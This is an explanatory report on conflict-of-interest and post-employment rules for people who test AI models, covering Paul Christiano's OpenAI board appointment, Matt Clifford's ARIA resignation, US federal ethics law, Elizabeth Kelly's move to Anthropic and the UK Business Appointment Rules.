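Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, where he started a project, later part of METR, to evaluate developers' models. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists his duties as designing and conducting tests of frontier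 models, especially for capabilities that matter to national security.

He had left OpenAI too long before for the one-year recusal to apply, unless the company still owed him money. He also had ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had once lived with Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and that he left its oversight trust when he joined the government.

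By the summer of 2026 Christiano was running the Alignment Research Center again, and he described himself on his website as a technical adviser to CAISI, where he had been technical lead. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that he was joining its board. He would also sit on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across all of OpenAI, and attend meetings of the company's own board as a non-voting observer.

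The announcement indicated that he would keep his government job. A footnote said that, as a senior technical adviser, he would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

Subpart F of the American ethics rules counts service on a nonprofit's board as employment, whether or not the nonprofit pays for it. Section 208 covers the financial interests of an organisation that an employee serves as a director, such as the Foundation's large stake in OpenAI. Working part-time would not have exempted him either. The statute, as reproduced in NIH's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), expressly includes "special" government employees, who work for the government temporarily or for a limited number of days.

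The rules on job-seeking would have applied to him from his first encouraging exchange with OpenAI, before the announcement. The date of that exchange is not public, so outsiders can't tell when he would have had to stop any work on OpenAI's models, or whether he was doing any.

Recusal from OpenAI's models would have left him free to test those of its competitors. If he concluded that an Anthropic model was dangerous, the finding could help OpenAI, which he now helped to govern. If he cleared the model, people could wonder whether his old ties to Anthropic had influenced him. Either judgement might be honest, but CAISI would find it hard to convince the disadvantaged company of that.

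He would also have kept learning about competitors' unreleased models and the weaknesses in their safeguards. That information would help OpenAI's safety committee judge whether OpenAI's own protections were good enough. It could influence his advice even if he never repeated a secret, because he could press OpenAI to fix a fault he had just seen in a competitor's model. And because CAISI can reuse its tests on several developers' models, he could have learned what OpenAI would face next even from designing a test for Google.

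Recusal from all model evaluations deals with most of this if it covers designing the tests and reading the results as well as running them. He would still know what he had learned about competitors since 2024. It also leaves unclear whether he could work on general policy, because a testing standard for every developer is not clearly an "OpenAI-related" matter. Section 208 would still bar him from working on such a standard if it would directly and predictably affect the Foundation's finances.

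Accounts differ on whether he kept the government job. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described his work for CAISI in the past tense. Financial News reported that he had left CAISI but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department. This may be a confused description of the same post, since CAISI is part of that department. Financial News also said his recusal covered government work related to OpenAI, "including model evaluations", which could mean evaluations of OpenAI's models alone. By 16 November, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, mentioned only a past government role when introducing him and noted that he was speaking as a private citizen. That is weak evidence that he had left, since a short podcast biography could easily omit an advisory post.

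Neither the Commerce Department nor NIST appears to have made a public statement about Christiano's appointment, his recusal or whether he still advises CAISI. The only detailed public terms of his recusal therefore come from OpenAI, whose board he joined. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained his reasons at length but did not mention his government job. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within three years at 15%, and thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it acted well.

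### Matt Clifford at ARIA and Anthropic

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds ambitious scientific research. Although ARIA does not test AI models, Clifford's attempt to chair it while working for Anthropic is the best-documented recent example of a government trying to manage someone holding a public post and an AI developer job at the same time.

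Clifford became ARIA's first chair in 2022. He helped create the taskforce that became AISI, and later advised Keir Starmer, then prime minister, on AI. His new job was to manage Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* described the job as full-time.

The science minister, McDonald (2026), told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in a letter that officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July 2026. They assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and in August they agreed terms with the department's interim permanent secretary. Under those terms, Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would stop the company from benefiting from what he learned at ARIA.

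The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, citing the technology news site Sifted, reported that Anthropic already supplied ARIA under a commercial licence. Anthropic said that Clifford had no part in those dealings and could not see them, because ARIA's executives and outside lawyers handled them separately.

The arrangement became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister that it created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made, what would prevent ARIA's commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether the government would ever judge a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. Although nobody had accused him of doing anything improper, Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it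 the next day. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, while The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out.

Liam Byrne, chair of a second committee, the Business and Trade Committee, asked the business secretary in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) what criteria officials had used and whether they had considered how the arrangement would look. He also asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies. He asked it to publish the assessments and advice and to reply by 11 September, but no reply appears to be public.

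McDonald answered some of these questions in a letter to Onwurah on 18 September. He gave the dates and a short description of the August terms, and said he had asked officials to consider how to strengthen the new department's handling of conflicts. He did not include the assessment. He also did not answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal, beyond expressing confidence that these particular terms were adequate.

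Clifford agreed to remain as chair until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. The terms for those two months went well beyond avoiding decisions about Anthropic:

- He had to stay out of any decision that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit by influencing the wider AI sector.
- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic.
- He could not use his position to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile, or appear to do so.
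- He had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions might conflict with his duties as chair, and raise any concerns.
- ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using these measures.

The ban on partnerships shows how one person's conflict of interest can harm a whole organisation. A project with Anthropic might have benefited ARIA, but ARIA could not have agreed to it even if Clifford had recused himself from the decision.

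### Whether recusal can manage two posts

Christiano's appointment shows why a government might want to allow dual roles. Few people have both built frontier models and tested them for a government. If he had to choose between his posts, either OpenAI's safety committee or CAISI would lose someone it could not easily replace. Recusal lets both bodies keep some of his time. Clifford's case also offers some support for dual roles. ARIA funds work in fields such as neurotechnology and climate science, and he could have chaired most discussions of that work without affecting Anthropic.

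A conflict of interest from a former job may fade with time, but someone who works for a developer and a testing body at once keeps acquiring new loyalties and secrets at both. Recusal can keep her out of a decision, but it can't make her forget a rival's weakness when she attends the developer's board meeting. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy made a related point about Clifford to The Guardian, arguing that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy into a company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution.

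The amount of work left after recusal helps show whether the arrangement makes sense. Suppose a tester spends four days a week testing models, one day for each of four developers, and the fifth day on recruitment. If she joins one developer's board and recuses herself only from testing its models, she loses one day's work, but she can still give its three competitors unfairly low scores and learn their secrets. If she recuses herself from all testing, she has only the one day of recruitment work left.

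By that measure Clifford's arrangement was more workable than a tester's would be, but it lasted only five days after becoming public. His resignation doesn't prove that the recusal would have failed, since the objection was largely to the conflict itself and he left before anyone could see how well the terms worked. But a testing body depends heavily on developers and the public believing its results, so it would find it harder than ARIA to explain why a staff member also worked for a company it tested.

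Someone who tests models, designs the tests or sees the confidential results should therefore have to give up one of the two posts. An adviser on unrelated work could reasonably keep both if the government itself published the terms and named someone to check compliance. Christiano's recusal from all model evaluations would have removed him from the work CAISI originally hired him to do. If CAISI still wanted his views on testing, it could end his appointment and consult him as it would any other director of a developer, without showing him its plans or results.

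## US federal law on jobs after government testing work

The hypothetical tester leaves the testing body on 28 February 2026 and joins developer B the next day. If the testing body is CAISI, federal law lets her do this. Congress makes some bank examiners wait before working for a bank they examined, but has set no waiting period for people who test AI models.

The main statute on what federal employees may do after leaving government is 18 U.S.C. 207, which Congress passed in 1962. The latest amendment listed in the U.S. Code, from 2018, deleted a paragraph about a Medicare advisory board. Breaking the statute is a crime, but most of it restricts whom former employees may contact, and very little of it restricts where they may work.

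### Contact with officials and help behind the scenes

Section 207's main restrictions apply only if the former employee communicates with or appears before a federal official, intends to influence the government, and acts for somebody else. The Office of Government Ethics explains these conditions, mostly through examples, in *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations.

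A short phone call to an old colleague about an open case is a communication. A former official can make an appearance without speaking. In one example, a company under investigation hires a former workplace-safety official, who attends a meeting with her old office as the company's paid adviser. She says nothing about the case, but she has still appeared with the intent to influence. The tester may have a drink with a friend from CAISI, but may not use the occasion to discuss B's test results on B's behalf.

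The tester may still help B privately. In another example, a government employee who administered a research contract later joins the contractor. A vice president asks her for a paper listing whom the company should contact at her old agency and what it should say to win more funding and settle a dispute, and she may write it. By the same reasoning, the tester could tell B which of her former colleagues is easiest to persuade, draft B's reply to CAISI's findings and coach the person who delivers it. She would break the rule only if she intended CAISI to know that the words were hers.

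She may also lobby members of Congress about the test, since the restriction covers contact with the executive branch and the courts. She may defend B's model in a newspaper article or at a large industry conference, even if half the audience works for the government.

Answering factual questions is usually allowed. If CAISI staff visit B's offices and ask how a logging tool works, she can tell them, but she can't argue that they tested it wrongly. Providing facts can also count as influence. In one example, a former Food and Drug Administration (FDA) medical officer sends his old agency a letter containing only trial data on his new employer's drug, which breaks the rule because the letter's purpose is to win approval.

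A few provisions do forbid help behind the scenes, though none would restrict someone doing ordinary engineering at B. One covers trade and treaty negotiations. Another bars former senior officials, for a year after they leave, from advising a foreign government with the intent to influence a US agency's decision. Oddly, on a plain reading, a senior CAISI tester who moved to AISI in London could not help it draft a request to CAISI during that year, but one who moved to OpenAI could help draft OpenAI's.

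### The permanent bar on matters she worked on

Former employees of any rank may not represent anyone else in a particular matter involving specific parties if they took part in it "personally and substantially". Even brief work can be substantial. In one example, a tax lawyer advises a colleague on strategy early in a case and does no further work on it. The bar applies to her even though the litigation runs for another ten years. A tester who suggested the attack that broke B's safeguards would probably be barred too, even if somebody else ran the test.

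Mechanical work may not count as substantial participation. It didn't for a programmer in another example, who wrote software for analysing trade complaints, entered the data for one complaint, ran the program and passed on the results. A tester who ran a standard script on B's model and forwarded the scores could make the same argument, but one who judged whether the safeguards had held could not. The hypothetical tester had already done half of B's assessment when she recused herself in December 2025, and recusal doesn't undo that work.

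The bar also applies no matter which company she represents. If she worked on CAISI's test of developer A's model, she can't contact CAISI on behalf of developer B to complain that the test was too easy.

The "permanent" bar lasts only as long as the matter does, which could be a short time. It applies only while the United States is a party to the matter or has a direct and substantial interest in it. In an antitrust example, that interest ends when the government closes the case. If CAISI delivers its report on B's model, deals with B's objections and closes the file in June 2026, the bar may no longer restrict the tester four months after they left.

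### Whether a model test involves specific parties

The permanent bar, like recusal on arrival, depends on whether a test is a particular matter involving specific parties. No published ruling seems to settle this for AI models, but one of the regulation's examples describes a similar case. Before applying for approval of a product, a company gives an agency details of the product's composition, intended uses and safety data. After several meetings, the agency advises the company on what further studies to run. This is already a matter involving specific parties, so an official who was substantially involved in preparing that advice can't leave and represent the company when it applies.

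CAISI's pre-release testing is similar, except that no application for approval follows, because CAISI does not approve models. This difference probably doesn't help the former tester, because an agreement to test one company's model is itself a transaction between identified parties. The Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a guide to government agreements, lists testing and evaluation among the uses of a cooperative research agreement, the standard arrangement between a federal laboratory and an outside partner.

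Even a test without an agreement could qualify if CAISI formally investigates a named company's model.

It is harder to tell where one matter ends and the next begins. The regulation almost always treats a contract as one matter, so if a single agreement covered every model that B releases, the tester might be unable to speak to CAISI about B's later models for as long as the agreement lasted. But an agency may divide a large umbrella contract if its parts are distinct enough. In one example, a Navy engineer oversees the clean-up of an oil spill in Maine and then joins the contractor. The Navy may let him negotiate with it over removing lead paint from housing in Connecticut under the same contract, because the work, place and time are all different.

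CAISI could treat each model covered by an agreement as a separate matter. A tester who had worked on only one model would then be free of the restriction on the others. A colleague who had negotiated or overseen the whole agreement would not, because the regulation treats that person as having participated in every part. Separate agreements are usually separate matters, so a developer that hopes to hire testers and send them to meetings with CAISI has some reason to prefer a new agreement for each model.

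General standards fall outside the permanent bar, even when it is clear which companies they will affect. In one example, an FDA employee drafts a rule requiring approval for a type of medical device that only three or four companies make or are developing. The rule is still general because other manufacturers could enter the market. The frontier AI market is similar. Unless she had been a senior employee, the tester could spend a year writing CAISI's standard for cybersecurity tests, then phone her old manager in her first week at B and argue for a looser version. That call might be more useful to B than anything she could say about a single test.

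### The two-year bar for managers

For two years after leaving, a manager may not represent anyone in a matter with specific parties that was pending under her "official responsibility" during her last year. This includes all the tests her staff were running, even those she never looked at, as long as she knows or should know that they were under her.

An employee who supervises nobody does not have official responsibility even for her own assignments, so this bar doesn't affect an ordinary tester.

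The two-year bar applies even to a manager who followed the recusal rules perfectly. In one example, an FDA division director recuses himself from the review of an Alzheimer's drug because his brother led the team that developed it. His deputy takes over, but the director keeps official responsibility for the review. Similarly, a former employee of A who ran CAISI's testing team could recuse herself from every test of A's models and still face the two-year bar on all of them. The tests would have fallen outside her official responsibility only if her agency had formally changed her job description.

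### Who counts as senior

For one year after leaving, senior employees also may not lobby their former agency for official action on any matter, including general policy and business that arose after they left. The tester's call about the cybersecurity standard would be illegal if she had been a senior employee.

Seniority under these rules mostly depends on salary. An employee is senior if her basic pay is at least 86.5% of level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) sets level II at $228,000, which makes the threshold $197,220. Basic pay excludes the supplement that federal employees receive for working in expensive areas. Even with that supplement, most federal salaries can't exceed level IV, which is $197,200, or $20 below the threshold. A tester could therefore fall outside the senior category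 even if CAISI relied heavily on her judgement.

This may change for specialists who are hard to recruit. The Office of Personnel Management's August rule, *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), makes level I the default maximum pay for jobs the government designates as critical. A tester paid $240,000 under that authority would presumably be senior. If she were paid exactly the level I rate, $253,100, she might count as "very senior", a category meant mainly for people like cabinet secretaries.

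The ban normally covers the whole department she worked in, which for CAISI is Commerce, although the Office of Government Ethics can designate parts of a department as separate agencies. The Office can also waive the ban for posts that are senior because of their pay. To get a waiver, an agency must show that the ban makes it unduly hard to recruit and that lifting it would not allow undue influence. CAISI could probably show the recruiting difficulty fairly easily, but undue influence would be harder to rule out, since a former senior tester would be lobbying people she had recently managed.

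The year begins when she leaves the senior position, even if she stays in government. If she spent her last twelve months in government in a lower-paid job, the ban would have expired before she joined B.

Very senior officials face a two-year ban instead. They may not lobby the agency they served in or anyone who holds an Executive Schedule post elsewhere in the executive branch. The ban lasted one year until Congress doubled it in 2007.

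The "very senior" category has a lower pay threshold in the Executive Office of the President, where level II is enough. This could affect CAISI's staff, because Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Any of them whose new post paid $228,000 would become very senior. If Commerce instead detailed them, they would count as employees of both organisations, and a former senior employee's one-year ban would cover both. The U.S. Code does not allow the ethics office to divide the Executive Office of the President into separate agencies, so that ban would cover the whole office.

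The law is less clear about staff who report to the White House without a formal transfer, an arrangement ABC News described in November. If nobody has detailed them there, the law may not treat the White House as their former agency. A senior tester could then leave and lobby the office that had been giving her instructions.

### The exception for technical information

An exception for sharing technical information could matter a great deal to former testers. The permanent, two-year and one-year bars do not apply to communications made "solely for the purpose of furnishing scientific or technological information" if the former employee follows procedures acceptable to the agency. Alternatively, the agency head can publish a certificate in the Federal Register stating that the former employee has outstanding technical qualifications, that the matter requires those qualifications and that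 the person's involvement would serve the national interest.

Some agencies have formal procedures, such as the one the Department of Energy's *Conduct of Employees and Former Employees* set up for people who want approval to give the department technical information. The Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 207(j) Waiver of Certain Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2002) supported a proposed waiver that would let a former employee give technical information to his old agency.

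Suppose CAISI can't reproduce a fault in B's monitoring system. With CAISI's approval, the tester could send the log files and explain what each field means. The exception would no longer cover her if she added that the logs proved CAISI wrong. An older version of the regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for scientific and technological information* (2003), made a similar distinction, warning former senior employees not to argue for accepting a proposal.

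A technical explanation can persuade without containing an argument. For example, a former CAISI employee might send the center ten logs in which a monitor worked and leave out two in which it failed. CAISI could reduce this risk by putting its questions in writing, asking for complete files, and having someone who never worked with her check the answers.

A separate exception lets former senior staff make unpaid statements based on their own special knowledge. It would not cover statements the tester makes for B as part of a paid job.

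### Part-time advisers and staff on loan

The permanent and two-year bars also cover temporary staff classed as special government employees. The one-year senior ban applies to them only if they worked on at least 60 days in the year before they left the senior post, and even a few minutes' work makes a day count. Officials multiply the hourly rate by 2,087 to check whether someone meets the salary threshold, which is equivalent to about $94.50 an hour in 2026.

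A part-time adviser can easily become subject to the one-year ban without noticing. In one example, an adviser who works two hours a day on 65 days at the qualifying rate of pay, then resigns, faces the same ban as a full-time official. Paul Christiano's advisory role at CAISI may have been a post of this kind.

A university researcher on loan to the government can also count as senior. Officials decide this by looking at the researcher's total pay, including the university's share, and at either how much of it the government covers or whether the post normally pays that much.

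Stricter rules apply to people whom private companies lend to agencies under chapter 37 of title 5. The Office of Government Ethics' *Post-Employment Conflict of Interest Restrictions* (2008) treats them all as senior, whatever their pay. For a year after the loan ends, they also may not help anyone with representations about a contract with that agency, even if they don't contact the agency themselves. But Congress originally allowed new loans under that chapter only until December 2007, so these rules may no longer apply to anyone.

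A rule in the Code of Federal Regulations also allows federal laboratories to lend staff to their partners in cooperative research agreements. A tester whom NIST sent to work at B's offices would still be a government employee and would later face the same restrictions as any other tester. An engineer from B who went to NIST under such an agreement is harder to classify. Section 207 treats a person detailed from one "entity" to another as an employee of both, but an informal visitor may not be on a detail. NIST would be wise to settle his status and his later obligations before he sees another company's model.

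### The one-year pay ban in procurement law

The closest thing to a waiting period in general federal law is 41 U.S.C. 2104, which bars certain former officials from accepting pay from a contractor as an employee, director or consultant for one year. It covers people who held specified roles in awarding or running a contract worth more than $10 million, such as the contracting officer, the programme manager or the head of the technical evaluation team. It also covers anyone who personally decided to award the contractor more than $10 million or approved a payment of that size.

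The one-year period starts when the person held the role or made the decision. An official who chose company B for a $12 million contract on 1 June 2025 could not accept pay from B until June 2026. She could work sooner for a separate division or affiliate of B that did not make similar products.

This ban will apply to very few model testers. Evaluating a model's safety is different from evaluating a bid, and under a cooperative research agreement the government may provide staff and equipment but may not pay its partner. CAISI's annual budget is also no larger than the contract threshold. The ban is more likely to apply to an official at a larger department who buys B's models for government use.

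A related statute, 18 U.S.C. 203, bars a former employee from sharing in fees that colleagues earned by representing clients to the government while she was still in government. This matters to a new law firm partner but has little effect on a salaried engineer.

### What she may tell B

None of the restrictions on contact would stop the tester from telling B's engineers how developer A protects its models, but other laws may, depending on what she knows and where the information came from.

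While she works for the government, its standards of conduct forbid her to use nonpublic information for private benefit. Copying A's test results in February to use at B in March would be a breach. But those standards apply to employees, so they stop covering her when she leaves.

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime to disclose companies' confidential information learned through government work. It covers anyone "being an officer or employee" of the United States, which suggests that it applies to current officers and employees. For private-sector staff on loan under chapter 37, it expressly covers anyone who "is or was" assigned to an agency. This difference makes it hard to argue that the act also binds ordinary employees after they leave.

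General trade secret law has no such limit. If the tester gave B the design of A's filters, prosecutors could treat it as theft, and A could sue both her and B. A would have to show that it had kept the design secret and that the secrecy had economic value, which should not be difficult for an unreleased model.

The tester's most useful knowledge may be of a weakness that A doesn't know about. NIST's standard cooperative research agreement (NIST, 2018) defines "proprietary information" as confidential information, possibly including trade secrets, that the partner provided and developed entirely at private expense. If the tester discovered a way past A's safeguards herself, A neither provided nor developed that information. The AI testing agreements are not public and may well have broader terms. They should, given what developers now hand over. The Japanese technology site XenoSpectrum reported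 on its page *Elizabeth Kelly* that CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI involve models whose safety controls the companies have deliberately removed.

CAISI's own plans may have even less protection. A description of the tests it will run on B's next model is not A's trade secret. Some of CAISI's national security work is presumably classified, and the tester must protect classified information even after she leaves. If the description isn't classified, she may be free to share it with B unless she signed a confidentiality agreement that covers it. PEER's *Post-Employment Regulations*, a guide from a group that supports public employees, similarly advises that former employees may share their knowledge with future employers, with few exceptions.

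Publishing results would shrink the problem, because B would gain little from a tester's memory of a report that anyone could read. But ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, so the amount that only insiders know has probably grown recently.

### Ethics pledges

Several presidents have required political appointees to sign pledges that go further than section 207. Ordinary civil servants did not have to sign them, so the pledges would not have covered most testers.

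Bill Clinton's 1993 order required senior appointees to pledge not to lobby their former agencies for five years. He revoked it in December 2000, just before he left office. George W. Bush did not require a pledge. Barack Obama introduced one in 2009 that extended the one-year ban for senior appointees to two years. In 2017 Donald Trump replaced it with a five-year ban on lobbying a former agency, but he released everyone from it four years later, at the end of his first term.

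Joe Biden's pledge of January 2021 restored the two-year ban. It also required senior appointees to promise that for one year they would not help others lobby officials they could not contact themselves. That promise addressed a large gap in section 207, which allows a former official to prepare what someone else will say in a meeting with those officials.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. He does not appear to have issued a replacement, so no pledge of this kind seems to be in force. A new order would still offer less certainty than a statute, because any sitting president could revoke it at any time.

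### Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), made the best-known move from the American testing body to a developer. She left on 5 February 2025 after about a year as director. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her work included reaching the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

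She then joined Anthropic. She was already there when the company hired Tarun Chhabra, another former Biden official, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* gives her title as Head of Beneficial Deployments and describes her work as ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity.

The law did not require her to wait, to ask permission or to publish any terms. Her public biographies mention no restrictions, and any advice she received from ethics officials is not public. Section 207 applies to her automatically, and her former duties indicate roughly how.

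If she took a substantial part in reaching the Anthropic agreement, as the account of her work suggests, she can't represent the company to the government on that matter for as long as it lasts. The ban could cover tests of models that did not exist when she left, because someone who helped set up the overall agreement counts as having worked on all its parts.

According to her official NIST biography, Elizabeth Kelly was responsible for the institute's leadership, management and oversight, so every test of a named developer's model in her final year was probably under her official responsibility. The two-year bar covering those tests ends on 5 February 2027. If her basic pay was above the threshold for senior staff, she also could not lobby her former agency for Anthropic on any matter until 5 February 2026.

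None of this would have stopped her from explaining to Anthropic, in her first week, how the institute made decisions. Nothing public suggests that she shared anything she should not have or contacted officials improperly, and her new job may involve little contact with CAISI. But outsiders cannot check, because neither the government nor Anthropic has to report which meetings she avoids.

Many other officials made similar moves. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted more than 100 senior members of the Biden administration who had joined the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. The group campaigns against corporate influence in government, and it counts lobbyists, investors and chip companies as part of the industry. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) explains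 that it searched for former officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. The count therefore can't show what share of all departing officials joined the industry, and few of those it names tested a model.

### When the tester's restrictions end

How much the tester can do for B depends heavily on her old salary and whether she managed anyone. In the first case, she was a junior employee with basic pay of $150,000 and no staff. In the second, she earned $210,000 and ran the team that tested A's and B's models. She did not work on procurement in either case.

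| Restriction | Junior tester | Senior tester |
|---|---|---|
| Working for B | None; she can start on 1 March 2026 | None; she can start on 1 March 2026 |
| Representing B in tests she worked on | Lasts as long as each matter does | Lasts as long as each matter does |
| Representing B in other tests pending under her in her last year | Does not apply | Ends on 28 February 2028 |
| Lobbying her former agency for B on any matter | Does not apply | Ends on 28 February 2027 |
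| Helping B's staff prepare for meetings with CAISI | None | None |

On Monday 2 March 2026, the junior tester could email CAISI to propose changes to a general standard she had helped write. She could also discuss a B model she had never tested, unless CAISI treated all of B's models as one matter. She would have to leave any dispute about the half-finished December assessment to a colleague, although she could tell that colleague what to say.

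The senior tester could make neither contact. She could not lobby CAISI about the standard until 1 March 2027. From that date she could also represent B on a model that had first reached CAISI after she left, if it was a separate matter. If one agreement covered all of B's models and CAISI had not divided it, she could not represent B on that model until at least 29 February 2028, or later if she had helped to negotiate or oversee the agreement. If she had been very senior, her lobbying ban would have run until 28 February 2028 and would also have covered top officials in other departments.

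## UK rules on jobs after government testing work

If the hypothetical tester had spent her two years at AISI instead of CAISI, she would have needed her department's approval before accepting developer B's offer. American law sets most restrictions in advance and applies them automatically to everyone who leaves, while British officials choose the restrictions for each new job under the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* (version dated 13 October 2025).

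The Rules cover permanent staff, people on fixed-term contracts, civil servants on secondment to other organisations, and special advisers, who are ministers' political appointees. An AISI researcher on a short "tour of duty" therefore has the same obligations under them as a career official of the same grade. The Rules don't mention staff whom a company lends to a department, so AISI would be wise to specify in the loan agreement what obligations they will have after the loan ends.

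The Rules are meant to stop the hope of a job from influencing an official's work, and to stop leavers from exploiting their government contacts or the sensitive information they saw. They are also meant to stop a company from gaining an improper advantage by hiring someone who knows about unannounced policy or has commercially valuable information about its competitors.

Under the British Rules, what a tester knows about developer A is a reason to restrict her move to developer B, even if she never speaks to the government again. Section 207, the main American statute, is not meant to protect one company's secrets from another.

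### Grades, waiting periods and pay

Her grade determines how long the Rules apply to her and who decides on her application. The Senior Civil Service (SCS) begins at pay band 1, which is mostly deputy directors. Grade 6 is just below it.

| Grade | How long the Rules apply | Which jobs need approval | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 6 and below | One year, or exceptionally up to two | Those that meet a trigger | The department |
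| SCS1 and SCS2 | Two years | Those that meet a trigger | The department |
| SCS3 (directors general) and permanent secretaries | Two years | All | Usually the prime minister, on the Civil Service Commission's advice |

The period runs from the last day of paid service. If someone was on temporary promotion when they left, their temporary grade counts. A department can extend the period from one year to two for a particular junior role if there is an exceptional case. A post with access to several developers' unreleased models seems a reasonable candidate, but AISI has not announced an extension for one.

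A permanent secretary must normally wait at least three months between leaving the civil service and starting an outside job. The Civil Service Commission can advise waiving the wait if the job raises no concern about propriety, or lengthening it to as much as two years. It can also declare the job unsuitable. Permanent secretaries and directors general normally face a two-year lobbying ban as well. More junior staff have no default wait or lobbying ban, so a tester faces either one only if her department imposes it.

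She can still have an income during a waiting period. Her department should first try to find her other government work for the duration. If it has nothing suitable, it can consider paying her, after consulting the Cabinet Office. One factor is whether she could reasonably have expected a wait. AISI pays staff outside its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, so three months' full pay would cost up to about £36,000.

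Redeployment would suit a tester well, because she could spend the waiting period in a temporary government job with no access to models. But it is not clear how a department would count that time, because conditions run from her last day of paid service and she would still be on the payroll.

### From ACOBA to the Civil Service Commission

In July 2025 the government announced that it would close the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which until that October advised on jobs for former ministers and the most senior officials. Since 13 October, former ministers have made new applications to the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards (ACOBA, 2025). Directors general, permanent secretaries and the most senior special advisers apply to the Civil Service Commission, an independent statutory body.

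For most paid jobs, the applicant's former department reviews the application before passing it to the Civil Service Commission, according to the Commission's *Application process for senior civil servants and special advisers*. Applications for unpaid and lower-risk roles go straight to the Commission. Even small jobs need the Commission's advice. Its *Advisory Board Member, UKAI Trade Organisation Limited* covers the case of Michael Potter, a former government chief digital officer at grade SCS3, who wanted a part-time seat on a trade body's advisory board.

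The change makes little direct difference to testers. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025), departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves. They already decided cases at a tester's likely grade under ACOBA. *The end of Acoba* (Markson, 2025) reports that the committee's final chair, Isabel Doverty, gave a parting warning that restructuring alone was not enough. She wanted simpler and stronger rules, and more commitment from departments.

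The Rules may soon change. Ministers asked the Civil Service Commission to recommend ways to strengthen them, and Markson's *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules* (2026) reported that public consultation began in June. The Commission's *Advising on exits* (2026) gave autumn 2026 as the review's completion date. In July, a separate watchdog, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, called for stronger rules, including possible sanctions for breaches, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026).

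### The triggers an AISI tester would meet

Someone at SCS2 or below needs approval for a new job only if at least one of seven triggers applies:

- In her last two years in the civil service, she helped develop policy affecting the new employer, or had access to unannounced policy or other privileged information affecting it.
- In those two years, she was responsible for a regulatory or other decision affecting it.
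- In those two years, she had any official dealings with it.
- At any time in her civil service career, she had continued or repeated official dealings with it.
- Her official duties gave her access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors.
- The new job involves lobbying the government or making representations to it.
- The new job is consultancy, and in her last two years she had official dealings with organisations involved in that area.

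The tester going to B would almost certainly meet four of these. She knows how AISI attacked B's safeguards, which is privileged information affecting B. She dealt with B officially while testing its model, probably more than once. She has also seen unreleased models from A, B's competitor.

It is less clear that she made a decision affecting B. AISI can't block a release, but her department could reasonably count it as a decision if she found that B's safeguards had failed. Whether the lobbying and consultancy triggers apply depends on what B hires her to do.

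Official dealings with at least one developer are easy to establish. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) to Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, describes a memorandum of understanding between the government and Anthropic that includes close work with AISI to evaluate AI capabilities and security risks.

The trigger for competitors' information applies even if the tester has had no dealings with her new employer. If she joined a third developer whose models she had never seen, she would still have to apply because of what she knew about A and B. This trigger has no two-year limit, so information from early in a long AISI career counts.

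She first decides for herself whether a trigger applies. Under the Cabinet Office's guidance on the Rules, she should then confirm her answer with her manager and human resources team. If she needs approval, she may not accept or announce the job until she has it. Someone in her management chain normally countersigns the form, so her managers will learn about B before she can accept. By contrast, an ordinary CAISI tester with no conflicting work could accept a job without telling anyone in advance.

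### How AISI's technical grades fit

No public source appears to match AISI's technical posts to civil service grades. Local Government Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute appoints law firm to £1m contract* describes the institute as a directorate of DSIT, so DSIT would have handled applications from staff leaving the institute before the government decided to divide the department.

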